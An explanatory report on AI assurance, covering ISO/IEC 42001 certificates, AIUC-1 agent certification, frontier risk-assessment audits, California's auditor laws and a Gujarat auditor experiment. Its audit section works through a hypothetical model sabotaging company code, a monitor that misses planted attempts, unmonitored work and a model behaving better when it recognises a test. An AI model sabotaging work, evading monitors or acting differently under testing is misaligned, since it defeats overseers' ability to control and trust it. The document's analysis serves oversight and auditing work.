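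The company chooses its own limit, as it does with test thresholds under the AI Act. A competitor with the same tool could set its limit at 15, accept the score of 12 without any age tests, and still be certified if it can justify its criteria.

A company may be certified without the auditors seeing its confidential records, source code or raw data. Under ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), usually called ISO/IEC 42006, the company must tell the certifier before the audit if it will withhold any of this material. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without it. If it can't, the audit cannot go ahead until the company arranges access. A certifier could face this decision if a vendor keeps its bias tests under attorney-client privilege.

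### Who checks the certifier

ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anyone. The accreditation bodies that check certifiers include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. They assess every certifier of management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1, and those that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42006 as well.

ISO/IEC published those additional rules in July 2025. Each auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one of them with AI systems, and at least 24 hours of training that covers this kind of audit. Team leaders must have worked under supervision on ISO/IEC 42001 audits, although until the end of 2027 three audits for the information-security standard can count instead. People who know security much better than AI may therefore lead many early audits.

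Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out a client's internal audits, whatever those audits are called. They can teach public courses and point out opportunities for improvement, provided they do not recommend specific solutions. These rules stop a certifier from assessing its own work, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fees. Certifiers also need suitable liability insurance, which covers their mistakes as certifiers but not harm from the client's AI products.

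Anyone can call themselves a certifier, so it is worth checking four things:

1. The certificate should name an accreditation body and normally carries its mark.
2. That body should belong to the international system in which accreditation bodies assess and recognise each other, long run by the International Accreditation Forum. ANAB, UKAS and RvA all do.
3. The accreditation should cover ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2022) for Schellman, the firm that certified Workday, lists the management-system standards for which UKAS had accredited it. Information security is on the list, but AI cannot be, because ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023. For current certificates, a buyer needs the current schedule.
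4. The certifier should confirm the certificate number. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* can be searched by company, number or standard.

The second check matters because anyone can use the word "accredited" too. AQX Cert's *Authorized Accreditation*, for example, names an "International Evaluation and Certification Center" as the company's accreditor and describes its assessments as AI-powered automated reviews. This doesn't show that its certificates are flawed, but a buyer who hasn't heard of the accreditor needs to find out who recognises it, and should not rely only on the accreditor's own register. An unaccredited certifier may also do careful work, but no accreditation body has checked it.

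### Reading a certificate line by line

The scope statement is the most informative line on a certificate. In ISOQAR's model statement, based on its own business, the company is an AI user of a hosted platform that checks and reports sales and marketing data. Only operations managers in the sales and marketing teams use the platform, and the certificate refers to revision 3 of the statement of applicability. The certificate therefore does not cover AI that ISOQAR develops or that its other departments use. If revision 4 later drops some controls, a reader would need to ask whether the certifier has reviewed the change.

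Certification scopes vary in breadth. ServiceNow, a business-software company, publishes a scope limited to the management system "supporting ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools that use its own models and other companies' models. Salesforce names three products in the title of its certificate: Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A customer using AI in another Salesforce product would have to check whether the scope includes that product.

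Anthropic (2025) announced its certification on 13 January 2025 and made the certificate available through its online Trust Center. The announcement includes some of the information in a certificate, but a customer needs the certificate for the rest.

| Line | In Anthropic's announcement | What to check on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Anthropic | The legal entity and locations |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The same number and year |
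| Certifier | Schellman Compliance, LLC | A number that matches Schellman's directory |
| Accreditation | ANAB | ANAB's mark |
| Scope | "our AI management system" | The roles, models, products and teams |
| Exclusions | None mentioned | The version of the statement of applicability, and which controls that version excludes |
| Expiry | Not given | Usually three years after the certification decision |

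The certificate's scope matters most here, because Anthropic trains models, sells access to them and uses them in its own work, and "our AI management system" could refer to all or only part of this. Anthropic still lists ISO/IEC 42001 in a help article about its commercial products, but that article refers users of its consumer products to another page. The certificate may therefore not cover the free version of Claude.

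If Schellman issued the certificate shortly before the announcement, it would normally expire around January 2028. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) lists a "created or renewed" date of 21 October 2025. That is the day the company joined the register, so it does not show that Schellman renewed the certificate then. The entry gives no scope, certificate number or expiry date.

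Anthropic describes the certificate as "independent validation" that it has implemented a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Confirming that a company has implemented a framework is closer to verification, in the sense used earlier. The announcement also says the certification builds on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks, but does not claim that Schellman assessed the thresholds in that policy.

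The certificates that Anthropic and Workday announced in early 2025 came before ISO/IEC 42006. That standard requires a certificate to give the version of the statement of applicability and to state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A vendor can write that it has a certified AI management system, but it should not put "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its screening tool. A customer can ask for the statement of applicability to find out which controls a company has left out. Some companies, such as SAP, publish theirs.

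### Why this does not show compliance with the EU AI Act

AIQI Consortium points out that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's practices, while the AI Act regulates individual AI systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not produce the technical file or the declaration of conformity that the vendor will need for its screening tool, and the tool might be outside the certificate's scope.

The standard also defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad, whereas the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could run an excellent management system devoted in large part to missed business opportunities, and it would still have to show that it had dealt with the harms the Act covers.

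The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, without modification, so its title is now EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. "EN" means only that it is a European standard. Unlike EN 18286, it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, though the new title may suggest otherwise. A certified company can still reuse many of its policies, records and risk assessments when it prepares for the Act, which may save considerable work.

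### Certifying an AI agent through AIUC-1

AIUC, the insurance company quoted earlier, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force across six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect prompts designed to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
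| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did |
| Society | 2 | Guard against misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Some requirements apply only to certain agents, and some are optional, including the one to flag high-risk outputs for human review. The two societal requirements are fairly light because a company can meet them by either implementing or documenting guardrails. A certificate therefore provides little evidence about catastrophic risk.

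Three parties take part in AIUC-1 certification. The company supplies its policies, records and technical evidence. An outside auditor reviews this material, which includes production code, configuration and logs, according to the audit firm Sensiba. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Schellman was the first authorised auditor, and BSI, the British standards and certification company, also does these audits. BSI's web page on AIUC-1 mentions that three bodies have accredited BSI, but their accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001.

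AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. A company limits which tools the agent can use, how much it can refund and how often, and logs each attempt. It can also require human approval, but this is a supplementary control. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Unlike an audit of a management system, this test can show directly that a control has failed.

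Sensiba reports that an agent has to face thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. Suppose it faces 3,000 attempts to get an unauthorised refund and none succeeds. If those attempts are typical of what it will meet in use, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts will succeed. An agent that meets 100,000 such attempts a year could still issue up to 100 unauthorised refunds. Real attackers also learn from failures and try new methods, so the true number could be higher.

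AIUC-1 requires outside tests at least every three months for adversarial attacks, harmful or off-topic answers, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. That is much more frequent than a yearly surveillance visit, but a company that updates its agent every two weeks will make about six updates between tests. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. He also recommends checking whether the vendor has ISO/IEC 42001, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and not the management system around it. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which version the auditor used.

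ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in February 2026 that its agents had obtained AIUC-1 certification and that this had enabled it to insure them. AIUC also uses the audits to set its prices, so a good result can affect what a client pays as well as what its customers think. But the certificate is not an insurance policy, so a business that buys a certified agent still needs to ask about the vendor's cover.

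### When the author of a standard also sells insurance

With ISO/IEC 42001, different bodies write the standard, certify companies and accredit the certifiers. AIUC writes its standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, sells insurance and publishes the list of accredited auditors. *AIUC-1*, an unsigned reference page, raises the concern that the same company sets the standard and issues the certificate. Insurance adds to the concern, because AIUC could gain customers by making the certificate easier to obtain.

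On the other hand, an insurer that certifies unsafe agents will have to pay more claims, so it has more reason to be strict than a certifier that earns the same fee whatever happens later. But if another insurer pays the claims and AIUC earns a commission on each policy, AIUC has less reason to be strict. Combining the roles also means that if AIUC's tests miss a flaw that many agents share, AIUC will both certify those agents and charge too little to insure them.

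In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC disclosed that it would benefit commercially if more companies used outside assurance, and said it had therefore kept its recommendations vendor-neutral. It wants banks to be free to use an equivalent method, provided that the assessor's independence, conflicts of interest and test methods are transparent. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". These statements are a good answer to the suspicion that AIUC was promoting its own product to regulators, but they do not remove the conflict between issuing certificates and selling insurance.

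The outside auditors provide some separation, since they examine the company's controls and write their own report, but AIUC still runs the tests and makes the final decision. Buyers can rely less on AIUC by asking for the auditor's report and the test results as well as the certificate. They may also want to know who invested in AIUC. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, whose models many agents use. A minority investor does not necessarily influence test results, but AIUC itself says assessors should disclose this kind of relationship.

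HITRUST, an American organisation best known for security certificates in health care, offers a narrower alternative. Its AI security certification, launched in late 2024, adds as many as 44 AI-specific requirements to one of its general security assessments, covering threats such as poisoned training data and manipulative prompts. An outside firm assesses the company's controls, then HITRUST checks the firm's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. As with AIUC-1, the final decision therefore rests with the organisation that wrote the standard. The certificate lasts one or two years, depending on the general assessment. Because its requirements are about security, it suits a hospital that wants to know whether attackers could get at patient data through an AI system, but it would not help an employer find out whether a screening tool treats older applicants fairly.

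### Risk methods and the NIST framework

None of these certificates confirms that a risk-assessment framework works. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that a company has a documented framework and uses it consistently. AIUC-1 requires a company to define its categories of risk and then tests the agent for some of them. HITRUST has a separate assessment of AI risk management, but it leads to a report rather than a certificate. ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management, is not meant for certification either.

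In principle, someone could create such a scheme, since third parties can certify processes as well as products. It would need a requirement that an assessor could test, such as whether a company's likelihood ratings matched what later happened, but few companies have a long enough record of outcomes to test this. Until one exists, a company that calls its framework "certified" most likely has a certificate for its management system, and a buyer should ask which standard the certificate is for and what it covers.

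NIST does not certify companies against its AI Risk Management Framework or accredit others to do so. The framework is voluntary guidance that each organisation adapts to its own situation. It lists desirable outcomes, such as staff training in AI risk, under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), but does not set a minimum for them or a tolerable level of risk.

A private firm can still compare a company's practices with the framework and publish its conclusion, as Coalfire did for Workday. The firm first has to turn NIST's outcomes into criteria that a company can pass or fail. Two firms could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company, so a reader needs the criteria as well as the conclusion. NIST also hosts a table that matches parts of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001. The framework's outcome on staff training, for instance, corresponds to the standard's clause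 on competence. A company can use the table to avoid collecting the same evidence twice, but the overlap does not make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a NIST certificate.

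## Commissioning an independent audit of a frontier risk assessment

An independent auditor can go further than certifying a management system and assess whether the evidence in a particular risk assessment supports its conclusion. The auditor can accept one part of the developer's argument and reject another. Frontier developers have a special need for this because nobody can compare a forecast about an unprecedented catastrophe with past outcomes, so the quality of the argument is most of what an outsider can check.

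A developer that voluntarily commissions an audit negotiates its terms, including what the auditor sees and who may read the report. Those terms largely determine how much anyone else can learn from the audit.

### Choosing the claims to test

Suppose a developer uses its newest model to write much of the company's software, and concludes in its risk report that the model is very unlikely to sabotage this work unnoticed. A second AI system, the monitor, reads the model's actions and flags suspicious ones. To test the monitor, staff planted 200 sabotage attempts, and it flagged 190. Human reviewers then caught five of the ten it missed. The developer therefore estimates in the report that 2.5% of attempts would go unnoticed (5 ÷ 200).

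An auditor could confirm these counts in a day, and the developer could then advertise an outside audit even though nobody had examined the argument. To examine the argument, the auditor has to ask what each figure depends on. The human reviewers' success rate comes from only ten cases, so their true success rate on attempts that the monitor misses could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (95% confidence interval). The estimate that 2.5% of attempts go unnoticed also assumes that the monitor reads all of the model's work. If a fifth of that work takes place outside the monitored system, and human reviewers catch half of the attempts there too, the share rises to 12%.

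| Claim | What the auditor needs | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches 95% of attempts | The planted attempts, and permission to add new ones | Staff planted cruder attempts than a capable model would make |
| Human reviewers catch half of the rest | Records of what the reviewers saw and decided | Reviewers knew that a test was under way |
| The monitor reads all of the model's work | Logs of internal use, to compare with the monitor's records | Some teams run the model elsewhere |
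| The model showed no wish to sabotage in tests | Full test transcripts and access to the model's internal workings | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |

The contract should list the claims to be tested and let the auditor add more, since the developer may never have written down the weakest assumption. In this example, the report might not mention unmonitored work.

### Access and time

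Brundage and colleagues list unpublished material that an auditor may need: the model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The computing records could reveal a large training run or an internal model that the risk report omits.

Developers have good reason to protect some of this material, because a thief could use it to copy a model or get around its safeguards. A few members of the audit team can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor would need to know which model wrote a summary, since one written by the model under audit would not be independent evidence.

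In a September 2026 letter, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked developers to admit several groups of evaluators and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Several groups are more likely than one to find a flaw. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would find it is 75% with two groups and about 88% with three. The gain is smaller if they all use the same methods.

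The time auditors have matters as much as their access. Suppose a team would need 30 working days, on average, to find a way around a model's safeguards, with the same chance of success each day. It would have about a 15% chance of finding one within five days, 49% within 20 days and 86% within 60 days. If testers had only a week, their failure to find a way around the safeguards is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong. An audit report should therefore give the number of days and people, and the date the auditors received working access, which may be later than the official start.

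### Who controls the report

If developers can veto publication, readers will see a biased sample of audits. Suppose ten developers each commission an audit, and four receive unfavourable reports. If those four block publication, the public will see only the six favourable reports and get a misleading overall impression, even if every report is accurate.

The September letter asks developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. Evaluators can keep that control and still let the company read a draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. A contract can give the company a fixed period, such as two weeks, to point out errors and request redactions, after which the auditor may publish. It should also let the auditor disclose that the audit took place and any refusal of access, even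 if the rest stays confidential.

Some redactions are reasonable, since a report that explains exactly how to defeat a monitor should not be published before the developer has fixed the monitor. But the auditor should read the full text and tell the public whether the redacted parts affect the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the complete report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, with a shorter version for everyone else. A buyer who receives the shorter version can ask whether the auditor or the company wrote it.

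### Payment and follow-up

The auditor's fee should not depend on the findings. A bonus for a favourable report is an obvious problem, but a contract can have a similar effect if the last payment is due when the company "accepts" the report rather than on a fixed date.

The contract should also cover what happens after the report. For each problem, the developer can state what it will do and by when, and the auditor can return to check. In the sabotage example, the report's conclusions would no longer be valid after changes such as a new model, a new monitor, or a decision to let the model change software without human review. Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional thorough reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance), extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of things that change quickly (such as a system's configuration).

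### What current audits lack

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition includes "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

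Most third-party assessments today would not meet this definition, because they rely on public information and products that anyone can use. Outsiders often cannot tell exactly how an evaluator ran a test, whether its result applies to other conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Developers who give evaluators private access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

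Brundage and colleagues say that publishing more documents would solve only part of this, since some details should stay confidential and others mean little to a non-expert. They also want audits to consider misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI, and to include models that the company uses only internally. The sabotage example concerns such a model, which a customer testing the company's public products would never encounter.

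The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that an audit report can state how much confidence it justifies.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can assess | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Now; the starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More unpublished information, and less on the company's word | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
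| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | The same full range | Not yet feasible |

In the sabotage example, an AAL-1 auditor might repeat the monitor test on material the developer supplies. An AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to discover the unmonitored work, by examining the developer's practices and asking staff how they use the model. Neither could rule out that the developer had hidden a model from them. The best audits today reach only AAL-1, so even they assume that the developer is basically honest.

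Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the insurer AIUC. The paper also states that not all of its listed authors endorse every claim. Its description of current practice is still easy to test, because a developer that disagrees could publish its contracts with evaluators. The assurance levels are harder to assess because nobody has yet carried out an audit at the top two.

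### A review that agreed with the conclusion but not all of the argument

In October 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its models' own misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. METR read the report without its public redactions and published a separate review, which agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement but disputed some of the reasoning and evidence behind it.

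A certificate could not have conveyed that result. Whether the stated level of risk is right and whether the argument for it is sound are separate questions, and a reader who hears only that "METR agreed" doesn't learn the answer to the second. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe both because it behaves well and because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage. A reviewer might reject the evidence of good behaviour but still accept the conclusion because of the model's limited abilities. The conclusion would then no longer hold once the developer released a much more capable model, even if the new model behaved just as well in tests.

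A reviewer of a written argument also has to rely on the developer for many facts. If the developer reports that its monitor reads all internal work, the reviewer can ask questions and look for contradictions, but needs logs to confirm the claim. A reviewer who agrees with the argument is therefore saying that its conclusion is reasonable if the developer's facts are right. Readers should look for where the reviewers explain which facts they checked themselves.

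### Auditors who want to be invited back

Auditors may hesitate to criticise a developer that decides whether to hire them again. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the State Assembly, told CalMatters that evaluators had told her they felt they had to be careful if they wanted developers to let them back in.

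These are frank admissions from people with a reason to defend their own work. They do not show that any particular report was too lenient, and neither Saurous nor Bauer-Kahan named one. But the pressure can affect even an honest auditor. A reviewer who is unsure whether a flaw deserves a paragraph or a footnote may choose the footnote, and readers would have no way to tell.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed, according to Jefferson Public Radio. She also wants evaluators to share their results so that they can judge the quality of each other's work.

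A pool would remove the direct link between a developer and an auditor's fee, but the pressure that Saurous described would remain if the developer could still choose which auditor to admit. Someone else would also have to choose the auditor. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, assigned environmental auditors to factories at random and paid them centrally. Even then, a developer could answer an unwelcome auditor slowly and provide poor access, unless the auditor had a legal right to the material.

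### California's independent verification organizations

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets California designate some AI auditors as Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs). An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing measures and methods for those assessments. In an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, California State Assembly staff described IVOs as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system does more than the legal minimum. Fathom, which employs one of Brundage's co-authors, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it, and technology trade associations opposed it.

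California's Government Operations Agency will run the scheme, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use, and documents that let the agency verify the application. The summary above the enacted text describes an earlier version with a state safety commission, which the final law does not create.

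The law lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but forbids terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. The agency must also consider whether the IVO has staff with technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the company in its operations and management. These rules would prohibit a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor who wants another contract would still have an incentive to please the company.

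The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance and funding. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

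No company has to hire an IVO or have an audit to develop, sell or use AI in California. The agency must publish a prominent statement that its criteria are not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system. A developer could therefore truthfully write that "a state-designated IVO assessed our model", but not that California had approved the model. The designation concerns the auditor's expertise and is closer to accreditation, in the sense used earlier, than to product certification.

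### How much an audit should count in court

SB 813 also affects lawsuits over harm from AI. If an auditor worked to a standard identified under the law, the fact that the audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq finds the exact meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The clause may not always help the developer. It refers to the fact of an audit, whatever the result. Suppose an auditor warns in March that a fifth of a model's work is unmonitored, the developer does nothing, and in June the model damages a customer's systems through unmonitored work. The developer can point out that it commissioned an audit, but the customer's lawyers can respond that it knew about the flaw. The developer might try to keep the report confidential by commissioning it through lawyers, as Workday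 did with its bias tests, but a court would be unlikely to let it use the audit in its defence while withholding the findings.

A 2025 draft of the bill would have protected developers much more. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General for three years at a time would have certified AI models and applications. If a model was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have had to rebut this. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the bill's successive versions.

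The law firm Pillsbury welcomed that draft because it would reduce regulatory uncertainty and encourage responsible innovation. The firm described the protection as an "affirmative defense", which usually requires the defendant to prove something, whereas the legislature's summary described a presumption in the defendant's favour. Supporters of such a reward argue that a voluntary audit costs money and may uncover embarrassing facts, so many companies will avoid it unless they get something in return. Legal protection would also give certifiers more clients, and might make developers easier to insure.

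The argument against the presumption is that the injured person had no part in choosing the certifier and may have no way to challenge its work. Developers may also prefer the most lenient of several competing certifiers, and the presumption would have made a lenient certificate more valuable. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the practical effect would have depended on how much evidence courts required to rebut the presumption, and most of that evidence would have been inside the company.

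The protection in the 2025 draft would have depended on the judgement of a private body that the developer paid, whereas US law protects some medical-device makers after a full FDA review. As long as the best available audits depend largely on what the company supplies, it seems safer to let courts weigh each audit with the other evidence.

### What California will require of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. It applies to anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a large developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably qualify. A voluntary review of an argument about sabotage might not qualify if no state law requires the controls it examines.

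CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out what a registered auditor must give the company:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results, with the documents that support them
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate
- a description of whether the company has followed its own safety standards, where these are within the scope
- the limitations of the audit, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access
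- a signed and dated statement that the auditor followed the law.

The limitations are the most useful item for an outside reader. They would show, for instance, that the auditor of the sabotage report never received the logs of internal use. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the public, so a buyer or journalist will still have to ask for it.

Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. They may not audit their own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. No one who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may join the audit team. Auditors may not seek a job with the company during the audit.

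Auditors may take a job with the developer after the audit. An earlier draft of the law would have made them wait 12 months, but the enacted version dropped this requirement. Brundage and colleagues rightly call for a waiting period both for auditors joining a developer and for developer staff becoming its auditors. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer soon has the same motive to be lenient as one who hopes for a second contract.

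Registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and the registry must carry a statement that California does not endorse the auditors on it. The registry will still contain some useful evidence, because each auditor has to submit its operating procedure and describe the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency will publish this, with trade secrets removed. A developer choosing an auditor could compare these descriptions, and a critic could check whether an auditor has any evidence that its tests predict real behaviour.

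### When the California rules start

Published accounts of the dates conflict. Mondaq's article, for example, gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the registry. The confusion comes from California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September to speed up both laws.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
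| Open the registry and start issuing numbers | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered people from selling or conducting covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The order brings forward the agency's work but not the ban on unregistered auditors. For about 13 months from December 2027, auditors will therefore be able to register but will not have to. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the state, so an auditor could not sue under it if the agency missed a deadline.

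SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the agency may not publish its criteria until May, so a company that says in February 2027 that it has hired a "California IVO" is probably mistaken. An audit in early 2027 may also fail to meet the condition in the lawsuit clause, because the auditor may have no standard identified under the law to follow.

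### Pledges to let evaluators in

Some developers have promised outside scrutiny before any law requires it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-like access to its systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match this, according to NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026). Such "embedded" evaluators could see how staff make decisions and notice problems that never reach a risk report. In the sabotage example, they might hear from a colleague that some teams run the model outside the monitored system.

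A pledge of employee-like access would be more informative if it also stated who selects the evaluators, who pays them, what they may publish and whether the company can dismiss them. Working beside the same people every day can also make evaluators reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having a second group who stay outside the company and read the first group's findings.

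The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor. President Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed it. According to the Associated Press, it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company's contract with its auditor will matter more to outsiders than its signature on the accord. An audit that checks only whether a company has internal controls would be closer to a management-system audit than to an examination of a risk argument.

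### From voluntary audits to required ones

Illinois will go further with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Those developers will no longer be able to avoid an unfavourable audit by not having one, which is the easiest way, but they may still be able to choose a friendly auditor.

California may follow. In his order, Newsom asked for advice on placing IVOs inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, on independently verifying their safety frameworks and risk assessments, and on whether an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models was feasible and would work. The order did not mandate a kill switch, although some headlines reported that it had.

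California's Government Operations Agency and four outside experts gave this advice in November in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main proposal on audits is that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards and would require independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models and give the state their unredacted findings.

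The report also responds to the pressure Saurous described. It recommends letting the state revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or technical skill. It also suggests that California consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own, CalMatters reports. Assigning auditors and giving the state unredacted reports would change three of the terms that developers now control: who the auditor is, what access is given and who reads the findings.

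An assignment system would need enough capable auditors. The work calls for an unusual range of skills, from cybersecurity to mental health, according to evaluation guidelines co-written by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. If only two groups in the country can test a monitor for sabotage, officials will have little choice, and revoking one group's licence would give the other a monopoly. The state would also have to keep its officials from favouring particular auditors or companies.

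O'Shaughnessy argues that when a company has an assessment only to satisfy the law, it tends to do the minimum, and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing, which a company may stage to reassure the public, and thinks that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A company can meet a duty to "obtain an annual audit" with a short checklist, but it is much harder to get by with so little effort if the law requires the company to give an independent auditor the logs, staff and time needed to challenge its main safety claims.

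The November proposals are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them before 7 December 2026. They cover only catastrophic risk, so for now they would not help an applicant rejected by a screening tool. The experts argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to evaluate other harms, such as discrimination.

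## How outside assurance fails, and how the failure shows

California's advisers suggest that officials, rather than developers, could choose the auditor. Researchers tested a similar arrangement on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their experiment gives unusually good evidence of how much an auditor's terms affect its reports. The later cases in this section lack experimental evidence, but each had a sign of failure that an outsider could have looked for.

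### Auditors paid by the factories they measured

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. For most of them, a certified private firm visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the safeguards looked strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

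Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They left 240 under the existing system and changed the terms for the other 233, which they had picked at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant its auditor by lottery.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
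- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of their study, Duflo and colleagues also rechecked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

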